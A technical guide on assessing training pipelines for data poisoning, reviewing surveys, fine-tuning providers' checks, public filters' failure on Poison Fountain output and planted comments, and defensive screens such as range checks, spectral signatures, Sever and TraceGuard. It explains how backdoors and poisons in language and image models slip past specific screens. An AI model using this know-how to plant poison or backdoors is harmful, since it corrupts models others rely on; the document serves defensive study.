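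An inaccessible dataset can still contain a lot of material written by outsiders. Among respondents with inaccessible data, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker who cannot get into a company's storage may be able to edit a public page that the company later copies.

Grosse and colleagues then compared the answers with the amounts of data that attackers alter in published research.

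| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that assume an attacker can alter this share | Respondents who took this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | under 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | under 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 30.3% |

The first two figures in the last column are upper estimates, because the answer options in the questionnaire did not match the ranges in the papers. A further 20.7% of respondents did not answer. Even so, the range that most researchers had studied was the least common in practice. (These are shares of the combined dataset. As a poisoning fraction ε_d, 10–30% is 0.11 to 0.43.)

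Poisoning may still be practical. The attack on linear heads used a poisoning fraction of 0.03, or 2.9% of the combined data, which is well below the usual range in those papers. Zhang's pre-training attack needed a thirtieth of that, though it was designed to plant a backdoor rather than reduce accuracy in general.

The figures may also overstate attackers' opportunity. Even if a company takes half its data from the web, any one attacker controls only a few of the pages. The attacker also has to trigger the backdoor after release, and only 4.7% of respondents gave third parties access to both the training data and the model's inputs. However, the third-party figures leave out employees and contractors, who may have much more access than any outsider.

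The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and about three-quarters of the respondents' companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. The survey is also more than three years old, so its percentages are more useful as history than as estimates for a pipeline in 2026. Its distinction between locked storage and public sources is still a good guide to what an assessor should ask.

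### Four kinds of check

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what quality checks companies apply to public data. The term "quality check" is also ambiguous. For example, engineers use "filtering" for at least four procedures, only one of which is meant to find poison.

| Procedure | What it tests | What it typically removes | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | Whether the training code can read the example | Corrupt files, missing labels | Any poison in a valid format |
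| Quality filter | Whether the example resembles useful data | Duplicates, garbled text, very short pages | Well-formed examples with wrong content |
| Content moderation | Whether the example contains prohibited material | Violence, hatred, sexual content | Inoffensive examples with wrong labels or a hidden trigger |
| Poison screen | Whether the example is unusual in a way that suggests tampering | Outliers, suspicious groups of examples | Poison that stays within the screen's limits |

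Against an unconstrained poison, the simplest of these checks may work best. A validator that rejects out-of-range pixel values would have stopped the gradient-cancelling images, even if its author knew nothing about poisoning. An assessor can give credit for that protection only on the route where the validator runs, and only while the rule stays in place. An engineer who later relaxes the range to accept a new camera may not realise that the range check was also a security control.

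How the pipeline handles examples that fail validation also matters. A validator that rejects the example and records its source gives the organisation a chance to notice an attack. One that cuts extreme values back to the permitted range lets a weaker version of the poison through and may keep no record of the original.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned instruction data for language models can look ordinary enough to pass data checks.

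### What fine-tuning providers say they check

Many organisations send their examples to a provider for fine-tuning. The published documentation of two large providers does not support the assumption that the provider looks for poison.

The mid-2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least ten examples in a particular file format. After training, OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 safety categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many of its answers in a category fail. The guide does not mention screening for poison. OpenAI is closing the service, which no longer accepts new users.

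Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks before and after training. In the 2025 version, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, Microsoft checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hatred and self-harm, and the job fails if any of these exceeds a set severity. It then simulates conversations with the trained model and checks the answers for the same kinds of content. Customers can't change the thresholds. The documentation doesn't mention poison. Anyone relying on the service should check the current wording.

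Complaints from users illustrate the difference between moderation and screening. In February 2025, Ayala wrote in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that Microsoft's service had rejected a dataset because some of its lines contained violence. Ayala's organisation needed those lines for a classifier it was building. A user of OpenAI's forum reported in *Fine-tuning blocked* that the moderation system had stopped a job because too many examples broke the usage policies, although the user's own check with OpenAI's moderation model had found nothing. Both accounts are unverified, but they suggest that OpenAI also moderates training files, which its guide does not mention, and that moderation can remove legitimate data.

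A poisoned dataset could pass all these checks. For example, someone could label a few hundred polite customer complaints as praise without any line containing prohibited content. The tests on the finished model are no more likely to reveal a backdoor, since the testers do not know the trigger.

The providers may do more than they publish, and have some reason not to describe their defences in detail. An assessor can ask for a written answer, but until one arrives should assume that these services only moderate content and validate formats, and that screening for poison is left to the customer. The provider's records may not help much after an incident. Microsoft states that its evaluation stores only the final verdict, deployable or not, and does not keep the training data.

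### Filters that judge form

The best evidence on whether quality filters remove poison by accident comes from language-model pre-training, where several developers have published their filters. This evidence is relevant to fine-tuning because smaller organisations may take examples from the same public collections or reuse the same filters.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested how public filters handle the output of a real poisoning service, Poison Fountain. It supplies website owners with faulty text and code to give to AI crawlers, which collect web pages for training. The researchers collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026. Three of them checked a sample by hand and found a defect in 66.5% of the code documents, such as broken logic or the misuse of a real programming interface.

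They then ran the code through the filters that the developers of StarCoder2, an open code model, had used on public source files. The filters passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. As a poison screen, the filters therefore had a detection rate of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0%, hardly better than deleting files at random. They also did not pick out the faulty files within the poisoned set, since 65.2% of the audited code that passed was defective, compared with 66.5% before filtering.

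The filters worked as intended. They check whether code is syntactically valid and has a normal structure, and 99.7% of the Poison Fountain code was syntactically valid. A program that sorts a list in the wrong order has the same structure as one that sorts it correctly. A checker has to run the program or understand its purpose to tell them apart.

Text filters have the same limitation. They measure things like length, repetition, the proportion of symbols and how predictable the next word is. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1952" get nearly the same score on all of these, and only a reader who knows the bridge or looks it up can tell which date is wrong. Some pipelines add a classifier trained to recognise good documents, but its scores also depend mostly on how closely a document resembles good examples. One such classifier, trained to recognise educational pages,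 gave Poison Fountain text a slightly higher average score than a sample of already filtered web text.

Survival rates for the Poison Fountain text varied far more than for the code. The filters behind three well-known web collections, C4, FineWeb and DCLM, kept 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of the text respectively. Zhang and colleagues found that the FineWeb and DCLM filters removed it mainly because its style resembles technical documentation, not because they detected the poison. FineWeb's filters kept even less real documentation, 0.3%. A company that wanted to train a model on technical manuals could not use such a filter, so it would lose the protection the filter happens to provide.

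Asking a language model to check the content may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the definition of a defect that the human annotators had used. The models' agreement with the human verdict ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with one another at 0.92.

A further test used three published sets of poison that earlier research had shown to affect models: film reviews with a backdoor, poisoned examples for code completion, and preference data that makes a chatbot obey harmful requests when a trigger is present. Each poisoned example had a clean counterpart. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often. This is stronger evidence than the Poison Fountain figures because the pairing rules out differences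 in subject or style as the cause, and because these poisons are known to affect models, whereas the researchers did not train any model to see whether Poison Fountain's output does harm.

All four pipelines in these tests are public. The filters that large AI companies keep private may be better, or simply different.

### Text planted on other people's pages

A poisoner without a website can plant comments on other people's web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often such comments would end up in a training set. They simulated the planting on stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites.

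The estimate of 0.13% is the product of three percentages. Of 181,857 pages from a public web archive, 3.4% had a comment section that the researchers could detect. When they replaced the comments with poison, 71.9% of the poison remained after plain-text extraction. Only 5.5% of the affected pages then passed the filters for general form, language and quality.

The filters rejected most of these pages with or without the poison. 7.2% of the pages passed with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between this and the pass rate for the poisoned pages. The filters assess each page as a whole, so comments averaging fewer than 40 words have little effect on the result.

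An attacker who picks a page at random has a 0.13% chance of success, so they would have to try every page in the archive to poison that share of it. Graf and colleagues compare this figure with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of one training collection, but the comparison makes the danger look more immediate than it is. They also note that some sites may have protection against automated comments that does not show in the stored copies, and that they tested only one pipeline. Even with a small chance on each page, though, an attacker who automates the work can poison many pages.

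Their poison also lost much of its effect after later training. They trained models to favour one company over a competitor, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference rate for that company by 19 percentage points, but the increase was only 2.6 points after instruction-tuning on clean data. Zhang's backdoor, at the same 0.1%, survived clean post-training. The comparison is loose because the models, kinds of poison and measures all differ, but an assessor should not rely on fine-tuning to remove poisoning from the original model.

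An organisation that fine-tunes on only a few thousand examples can ask where each one came from, and it can often drop comments and other user-submitted text from copied pages. Graf and colleagues suggest, among other defences, a filter that takes provenance into account, for example by treating pages with open comment forms as riskier.

### How many pipelines screen for poison

A search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that measures how many pipelines screen their training data for poison, so there is still no figure to support Lu and colleagues' remark that pipelines without sanitisation are "not uncommon". The provider documents and the tests of public filters make the remark more believable, but they don't show how many pipelines lack sanitisation.

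*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that poisoning did occur in practice, though respondents seemed to worry more about ordinary security problems such as access control. Of the respondents, 82% said they knew about machine learning, while 28.7% said they knew about attacks on it.

IO, which sells compliance software, had a polling firm survey 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers in Britain and the United States in July and August 2025. It reported that 26% of the organisations had fallen victim to data poisoning in the previous year (IO, 2025). IO does not explain in its press release how the respondents recognised the poisoning. Some may have counted any bad data as an attack, and others may have missed a successful backdoor, so the true figure could be lower or higher. IO gives no figure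 for screening.

In another survey, by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their main concern about AI security and 10% named data poisoning, according to the security company Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* of December 2025. An organisation with little concern about poisoning is less likely to have built a screen for it, but an assessor still has to ask whether it has one.

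Recent academic evidence is limited. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a cybersecurity background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning made no detectable difference. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result is one more reason for an assessor to interview both the security staff and the engineers who built the pipeline.

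### Legal duties and official advice

The clearest candidate for a legal duty to screen training data is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but does not prescribe a particular screening method. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, and many fine-tuned models will fall outside the high-risk category. For example, a company that adapts a model to sort its own support tickets may well have no duty under this article.

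NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary. It classifies attacks and possible defences, so it can help an assessor look for gaps, but an organisation cannot pass or fail it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and other agencies jointly published guidance on AI data security on 23 May 2025. This guidance is also advisory, and it covers data throughout a system's life. For data collection and processing, it recommends measures to ensure integrity, authenticity and access control, and lists maliciously modified data among the risks. For model building, it recommends protecting the data against tampering. A contract can make such advice binding, so an assessor should check what customers and suppliers have agreed as well as what the law requires.

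### Records and a simple test

Good records let an assessor check what people say about a pipeline. At an industry meeting in September 2025, participants proposed treating datasets and fine-tuning pipelines as part of the software supply chain, which would include recording where training data came from and keeping hashes of it, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026). A hash is a short value computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different hash.

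A hash can show that the training file is the one somebody approved, but not that the approved file was clean. Hashes are also of little use for recognising known poison. Poison Fountain generates new material for each request, and 98% of the responses that Zhang and colleagues collected were unique, so a list of old hashes would not catch the next batch.

The most useful record lists each example's source and date, the account that submitted it and whoever supplied the label. For each training run, it also gives the hash of the data that the training code actually read, the version and threshold of every check, and the number of examples each check removed. If a check has removed nothing in a year, the data may be very clean, or somebody may have switched the check off.

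If the records are missing, the assessor can test a copy of the pipeline with the owner's permission. The test examples should be harmless and easy to trace: an image array with values 100 times the maximum, an image of pure noise within the normal range, and an ordinary picture with an obviously wrong label. The assessor submits them through every route that outsiders or staff could use, then looks for them in the data that reaches the training code.

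If the array's oversized values arrive unchanged, that route is open to unconstrained poison. If they arrive clipped to the normal range, the pipeline has limited the attacker without detecting anything. If the array is rejected, some check works on that route, and it should be clear from the log whether a format rule or a screen rejected it.

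## Choosing a screen and setting its threshold

If the oversized test array reaches the training code unchanged, the easiest fix is to check the range of values. Screens that catch less obvious poison need more inputs, such as labels, feature vectors or a model trained on the suspect data. The table lists seven common screens, roughly in order of how much computation they need.

| Screen | Score for each example | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
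|---|---|---|---|
| Value range | Largest and smallest value | Known limits | Anything within the limits |
| Distance from class centre | Distance from the typical example with the same label | Labels and a reliable centre | Poisons that stay near the centre |
| Nearest neighbours | Average distance from the k most similar examples | A good measure of similarity | Tight groups of poisons |
| Training loss | How badly a trained model fits the example | A trained model | Poisons that the model has learned to fit |
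| Spectral signature | Position along the direction in which a class's features vary most | Features, and a guess at the amount of poison | Poisons whose features mix with clean ones |
| Activation clustering | Membership of the smaller of two clusters | Features from a trained model | Poisons that form no cluster of their own |
| Sever | Position along the direction in which the gradients vary most | A gradient for every example, and repeated training | Poisons whose gradients resemble clean ones |

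Screens that need little compute are still useful in a pipeline that can also run the compute-heavy ones. Several of the compute-heavy screens average over the data, and a few enormous values can distort an average enough to spoil the result, so it makes sense to remove those values first with a low-compute screen.

### Value ranges

A range check rejects an example if any of its values lies outside fixed limits. It takes one pass through the data, and if the limits come from the data format, it never removes a valid example.

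Ordinary 8-bit image files already enforce such limits, so extreme poisons should matter most where a pipeline accepts raw arrays of numbers (tensors) or feature vectors. This is an inference from how the formats work, not a result from an experiment comparing the two kinds of input. The closest work is a 2023 paper by Lu and colleagues, which gives pixel values between 0 and 1 as an example of a limit that gradient cancelling can respect.

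Some image formats allow larger values. A 16-bit file stores values up to 65,535, so if the decoding software divides by 255, as it would for an 8-bit file, a white pixel comes out as 257 instead of 1. Other formats store decimals with no practical maximum. The range check therefore belongs after all decoding and scaling, on the numbers that the training code will read.

A range check offers less protection for feature vectors, because poisoned ones can be almost normal in size.

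In their SaTML paper, Lu and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the defender drops anything out of range. The attack, feature matching, first computes feature vectors that would ruin the linear head, then searches for images that produce them. The search penalises distance from real images, with the penalty weighted by β. With the ResNet-50 and 1,500 poisons, it still produced some images with abnormally large values.

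At β = 0.25, 181 of the poisons (12.1%) were out of range, and removing them cut the accuracy loss by two-thirds, from 21.53 points to 7.21. At β = 0.1, which allows larger changes, 274 (18.2%) were out of range, and removing them cut the loss from 33.45 points to 6.65. Removing so few poisons may have such a large effect because the gradients of the whole set have to add up to a particular total, and removing the largest contributors changes that total. The paper does not test this explanation.

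The remaining poisons still caused a loss of 7.21 points, more than the 4.40 points that gradient cancelling achieved on the same task with limits on its images. On the ResNet-18, feature matching at β = 0.25 kept its poisons roughly within the normal range, so a range check would have removed few of them and left most of the 6.30-point loss. The paper also gives no false positive rate, since it reports removing only poisons.

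### Distance from the class centre

The next screen measures the distance of an example x from the centre c of its class y, s(x, y) = ‖x − c‖. The distance can be computed on raw pixels, which is enough to find noise of very large magnitude, or on feature vectors from a pre-trained network, which is better for finding unusual content.

Poison can corrupt this screen by moving the centre. In the toy spam filter, this caused a threshold of 5 to remove the whole legitimate class, an error statisticians call swamping. In the opposite error, masking, outliers distort the statistics so much that they no longer look unusual.

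Masking affects the common rule of removing anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the clean values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every poison has the same value D. Let ε be the poison's share of the combined data. The combined mean is then εD, so each poison lies (1 − ε)D away from it. The combined variance is

(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)D².

When D is large, the second term dominates, and the distance of the poisons in standard deviations approaches

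√((1 − ε)/ε) = 1/√ε_d.

More extreme poisons raise the mean and the standard deviation in proportion, so the poisons can never be more than 1/√ε_d standard deviations from the mean, however extreme they are. This limit is 5.8 at a poisoning fraction ε_d of 3%, and it falls below 3 once the fraction passes one-ninth, or about 11%. For example, with 100 clean values and 12 poisons at 1,000, the mean is 107 and the standard deviation is 309. The poisons are only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, and would be even at a million, so the three-standard-deviation rule keeps them all.

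If the defender applies the rule to each class separately, the limit depends on the poisoning fraction within the class. Suppose an attacker adds 1,500 poisons with the same label to a dataset of ten classes with 5,000 images each. The poisoning fraction is 3% overall but 30% in that class, so the limit for that class is 1.8 standard deviations.

Medians fix the problem because they depend on the order of the values, not their size. In the example with 112 values, the median is about 0.15 if the clean values follow a bell curve. The defender can replace the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 to put it on the same scale. This gives a spread of about 1.16, and the poisons lie more than 800 times that distance from the median. Using the median also fixes the toy filter. The legitimate class with counts of 1, 2, 3 and 30 has a median of 2.5, so the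 threshold of 5 now removes only the poison. For vectors, the defender can take the median of each entry separately. The method fails if poison makes up half or more of a class.

The other repair is to use a trusted reference set, made up of examples whose provenance the organisation knows well. The defender computes the centre and spread from these examples alone, so poison elsewhere in the data cannot shift either value. The reference set has to cover the variety of the real data, or the screen will flag legitimate examples such as the first images from a new camera. It also needs stricter access control than the rest of the data, since anyone who can edit it can change what the screen accepts.

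### Nearest neighbours and training loss

Many classes have no single centre. A class of dogs may contain both photographs and drawings, and its mean resembles neither. A nearest-neighbour screen handles such classes by scoring each example on its average distance from the k examples most like it, so a drawing of a dog passes as long as there are other drawings. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a version that measures these distances in the feature space of a lightly fine-tuned network. Comparing every pair among 51,500 examples means computing about 1.3 billion distances, which is practical for short vectors, and approximate search reduces the work for larger datasets.

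A nearest-neighbour screen can miss poisons that are close to one another. If an attacker submits the same harmful image 50 times and k is 10, every copy has ten neighbours at a distance of zero and looks normal. Removing duplicates first deals with exact copies. For near-copies, the defender can measure distances to a trusted reference set instead. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) adds that nearest-neighbour methods work poorly on high-dimensional data.

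A screen based on training loss flags the examples that a trained model fits worst. It works well for scattered labelling mistakes, because the model can learn the right answer from the other examples. But it can fail completely when the poisons have already changed the model.

The poisoned toy filter misclassifies four of the six real messages, but it classifies the message with 30 exclamation marks as legitimate, in agreement with the false label. A defender who removes every misclassified message will discard four clean examples and keep the poison. Diakonikolas and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where outliers that worked together often had a lower loss than the real data.

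Computing the loss with a model trained only on trusted examples is safer. Training a linear head this way takes little compute, but a head trained on a few hundred examples will misclassify many clean ones, so the screen will have more false positives.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Distance from the centre is not very sensitive to a shift in one direction when a feature vector has hundreds of entries. If clean vectors have 512 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, their distance from the centre is typically about 22.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A poison shifted by 5 standard deviations in one direction has a typical distance of about 23.2, which is well within the normal spread. Someone who knew the direction of the shift could measure along it and see the full 5 standard deviations.

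The screen in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) works on one class at a time and finds a likely direction from the data.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the feature vector R(x) of each example in the class.
2. Subtract the class mean R̂ from every vector.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred vectors vary most. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into directions ordered by how much of the variation each explains.
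4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̂) · v)², remove the examples with the highest scores, and retrain from scratch.

If a group of poisons shares a feature that the clean examples lack, that feature adds variation along one direction. When the researchers added cars with a backdoor trigger to the cat class, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. In their CIFAR-10 tests, they could often remove every poison, and retraining brought the backdoor's success rate to within 1% of a clean network's. By contrast, the lengths of the feature vectors overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned images.

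According to the theory, the method works if the squared distance between the two group means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction and ε is the poison's share of the class. To meet this condition, the means must be about 11σ apart for a share of 5% and about 24σ apart for 1%. The method may still work when the condition is not met, but the condition suggests that small groups of poisons are harder to find.

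The method also needs an upper bound on the number of poisons, because it removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a bound of 250 on CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes. If only one class contains poison, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean, so the method discards at least 7% of the clean data.

Tran and colleagues found that the method fails on raw pixels. They argue that a network learns to amplify a backdoor trigger because the trigger strongly predicts the label, and that this separates the poisoned features from the clean ones. A frozen extractor that never trained on the poison has not learned to amplify the trigger. The method may therefore work less well for someone who trains only a linear head, unless they train a separate network for screening.

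The idea is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, after training a model on the suspect data, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses a similar score. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had already shown its limits by testing it on poisons that keep a plausible label and do not show the trigger. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the researchers specified which class to examine and let the screen flag 135 images. It found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes and almost half of them for one pair.

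Activation clustering also looks for a group within a class. In the version that Gupta and Passerone describe, the defender takes the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, splits each class into two clusters and removes the smaller one. They report that it detected backdoors almost perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but fails when the poisons do not form a separate cluster. The algorithm also splits clean classes in two. It might divide a class of dogs into photographs and drawings, and a defender who removed the smaller cluster without inspecting it would lose all the drawings.

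*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that spectral and activation filters work against many poisons with false labels or a fixed visible patch. Many classical defences work less well when the trigger differs from image to image, because the poisoned images then have less in common.

### Removal by gradient

Sever applies the spectral calculation to gradients. The defender trains the model as usual, computes the gradient of the loss on each example at the trained weights, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. Each example's score is the square of its gradient's position along that direction. The defender removes some of the highest-scoring examples, trains again, and repeats until the remaining variation is small.

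Sever targets a poison's effect on the model. A group of poisons can shift the weights only if its gradients are large and point in a consistent direction, and those two properties produce the variation that Sever measures. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the example's features multiplied by the size of the model's error, so the score depends on both. An odd image that the model already handles well scores low because it has little influence on the model.

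Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the remaining error does not grow with the number of weights if the clean gradients do not vary too much in any direction. In their test on the Enron emails with 1% poison, the error rate was 7.4% with Sever and 13.4% to 20.5% with other defences. The error rate without poison was 3%, so poisoning more than doubled it even with Sever.

Lu and colleagues tested Sever against gradient cancelling in 2023, using logistic regression on MNIST handwritten digits. They also tried poisons with values clipped to the range of the clean data. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost.

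| Poisoning fraction | No defence | Sever | Clipped values | Clipped values and Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| 10% | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| 100% | 67.01 | 65.01 | 28.99 | 27.89 |

(The same paper elsewhere gives the undefended loss at 3% as 22.97 points.) Sever removed almost half of the damage at 3% but very little at 10%, probably because each poison needs a smaller gradient when there are more of them and so stands out less. Other defences did worse. Removing the examples with the greatest estimated influence on the model reduced the loss only from 22.79 to 21.99 points.

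A defender can clip training data to the clean range, although Lu and colleagues present clipping as something an attacker might do to get past defences. In the table, clipping left less damage than Sever at every fraction, except on two small neural networks at 3%, where the two were about equal. This suggests building a range check before a more compute-intensive screen. Rejecting out-of-range examples should work better than clipping them, since clipping leaves a weakened poison in the data. An attacker who optimised within the range from the start might do more damage than these clipped poisons, which is a reason to test a screen with poisons designed to pass it.

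The comparison gave Sever an advantage by removing exactly as many examples as the attacker had added, a number that a real defender does not know.

The memory Sever needs grows with the number of weights the pipeline trains. For a linear head with 5,130 weights and constant terms, the gradients for 51,500 examples form a table of about 264 million numbers, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. When fine-tuning updates a billion weights, each example's gradient has a billion entries, so the defender has to compress the gradients or restrict the calculation to a few layers.

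### How many of the flags are false

Every one of these screens except a fixed range check needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold catches more poison at the cost of more clean data. The share of flagged examples that are really poison also depends on how much poison there is. If a dataset has P poisons and N clean examples, a screen with detection rate d and false positive rate f gives

share of flags that are poison = dP / (dP + fN).

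A screen that detects every poison but has a false positive rate of 1% will flag 500 of 50,000 clean examples, however many poisons the attacker adds. If there are 1,500 poisons, 75% of the 2,000 flagged examples are poison. If there are 50 poisons, only 9% of the 550 flagged examples are. If nobody has attacked the dataset, all 500 flags are false. A flag is therefore weak evidence against the person who supplied the example.

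For the same reason, accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor guide to performance in a pipeline. Gupta and Passerone trained classifiers to tell normal images from ones they had altered, and tested them mainly on sets in which half the images were altered. Their weakest classifier was 96.67% accurate in an early test. If it misclassified clean and altered images at the same rate, it would flag about 1,670 clean images in the dataset with 50 poisons, and fewer than 3% of the images it flagged would be poisons.

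To choose the threshold, the defender can score a trusted reference set, decide what share of clean data is acceptable to lose, and set the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds. For a false positive rate of 1%, the two highest scores in a set of 200 examples determine the threshold, so it could easily be far off. A set of 2,000 has 20 examples above the threshold, which is better, but the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

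The total number of flags can also show that something has changed. In a dataset of 50,000 images, those rates correspond to about 300 to 700 false flags, so a total of 2,000 would be a clear sign even before anyone examined an image. If 50 poisons brought the total to 550, the count would not reveal them, because it would still be within the normal range.

How strict the threshold can be depends on what the pipeline does with flagged examples. Automatic removal discards a clean example with every false flag. If a person reviews the flags instead, they can restore the clean examples, and 550 flags at half a minute each take under five hours. A reviewer will easily recognise coloured noise but may miss a subtle poison, so it helps to group the flags by source. If 40 of them come from one account that supplied only 60 examples, that account is worth investigating even if its images look normal.

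### TraceGuard and the loss of clean data

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a filter meant to choose how much data to remove without knowing how much is poisoned. The filter is designed for images paired with text, such as captions. It uses public pre-trained encoders to find each example's nearest neighbours among the images and among the texts, then checks whether the two sets agree. If an attacker has given a picture of a dog the caption "a red bus", the sets will disagree, because similar pictures will have captions about dogs. Other measures look for repeated phrases and for phrases whose removal makes the text fit the image better.

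TraceGuard ranks the examples on each of these measures because the raw scores have different scales. It looks for examples near the top of several rankings and sets its threshold where agreement between the rankings drops. Because the defender does not have to train the final model first, TraceGuard takes less compute than Sever or spectral signatures when that model is large.

Across 19 poisoned datasets, TraceGuard detected 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean ones. The filter with the next-best detection rate averaged 46.9% and removed 23.0% of the clean data. Against one backdoor, the attack worked 4.2% of the time after TraceGuard's filtering, but more than 87% of the time when the same number of examples was removed at random. The tests covered targeted attacks and backdoors, so these figures don't measure how well the filter would handle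 poison meant to lower overall accuracy.

A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisons, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the poisons TraceGuard detected left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing all of them reduced it to 1.6%. A few missed poisons can be enough for an attack to succeed, so a defender who tests a screen with planted poison should also train a model on the remaining data and measure the harm.

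An average false positive rate of 5.4% means losing a substantial amount of clean data, such as 2,700 examples from a dataset of 50,000. If that dataset also contained 50 poisons and the same detection rate applied, fewer than 2% of the removed examples would be poison. The false positive rate also varied widely, from zero on three of the datasets to 16.2% on another.

Filtering raised the trained model's accuracy on clean inputs from 39.5% to 50.3% against one backdoor, because the poison had been harming ordinary performance, but lowered it by 14 points against another attack. A poor choice of which examples to remove does not seem to explain the drop, since a comparison filter that was given the poison labels and removed the same number of examples left the model slightly less accurate still.

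The results on clean datasets are more worrying for everyday use. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on data with no poison, it removed 5–10% of the examples from single-source datasets and 20% from a mixture of sources. When they varied the amount of poison for one backdoor, TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four rates tested below 5%. It worked well at 20% poison, where the attack success rate was 4.0%, compared with 97.6% for a filter that always removed 5% of the data. A pipeline with occasional small attacks would thus lose clean examples on every run and might get little protection. TraceGuard could help more in a pipeline that takes large batches from an unknown supplier.

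The lost examples are also unlikely to be a random sample, because screens that look for unusual data tend to remove rare but legitimate examples first. If 300 of 50,000 road photographs were taken at night, a screen with a 1% false positive rate could remove 500 images, including every night photograph. The model would then fail in the dark, but overall accuracy would barely change on a test set with few night photographs. The defender can detect this before training by counting false positives separately for each class and source, and can then set a separate threshold for night photographs or have a person review them.

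## Testing the screen with poisons that stay within its limits

Removing every unconstrained poison is an easy test for a screen, because nobody designed those poisons to evade it. Suppose the toy spam filter's owner removes any message labelled legitimate whose count of exclamation marks is more than 10 away from a trusted mean of 2. The screen removes the message with 30 exclamation marks, so its detection rate is 100%, but it still accepts messages with up to 12. An attacker who submits five messages with 12 each, all labelled legitimate, moves the legitimate mean to 8.25, just above the spam mean, and causes the same four errors out of six as the single message with 30.

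Sever, the gradient-based screen from the previous section, had the same weakness on a larger scale. In the 2023 tests by Lu and colleagues with 3% poison, it undid almost half the damage that unlimited poisons did to a logistic regression, but only 14% of the smaller damage from clipped poisons. For a small convolutional network, it undid 42% and 26%, respectively.

### The worst that a screen lets through

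A better measure of a screen is the most damage an attacker could do with a given number of poisons that all pass it. Testing attacks gives only a lower limit on this damage, since somebody may later find a better attack. For simple models, Steinhardt and colleagues show how to calculate an approximate upper limit that holds for every attack.

Take any set of weights w for the model, and let ℓ(w; x, y) be the loss of w on an example x with label y. Define

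U(w) = L(w) + ε_d × max ℓ(w; x, y),

where L(w) is the average loss on the clean data and the maximum runs over all the points that the screen accepts. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so the total after training cannot be higher than the total at w. The total at w cannot be higher than U(w), because no poison can add more than the worst accepted point would. And since losses are never negative, the loss on the clean data alone cannot be higher than the total. So the trained model's loss on clean data is at most U(w), whichever w the defender chose, and the defender can look for the w that makes U(w) smallest.

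For example, suppose some w has a clean loss of 0.03 and the worst point the screen accepts has a loss of 1.5. At a poisoning fraction of 3%, U(w) is 0.03 + 0.045 = 0.075. A support vector machine's loss is at least 1 on every example it misclassifies, so no attack of that size can raise its error above about 7.5%. The earlier ceiling from Suya and colleagues, L + ε_d × ℓ(S), comes from the same argument with w fixed at the clean model, so it is simpler to compute but often looser.

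The calculation also produces a candidate attack. If the accepted region is fixed and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), this attack raises the training loss close to the limit on large datasets, so the limit is not overly pessimistic. On text, the attack fell well short of the limit, partly because the limit ignores the requirement that word counts be whole numbers.

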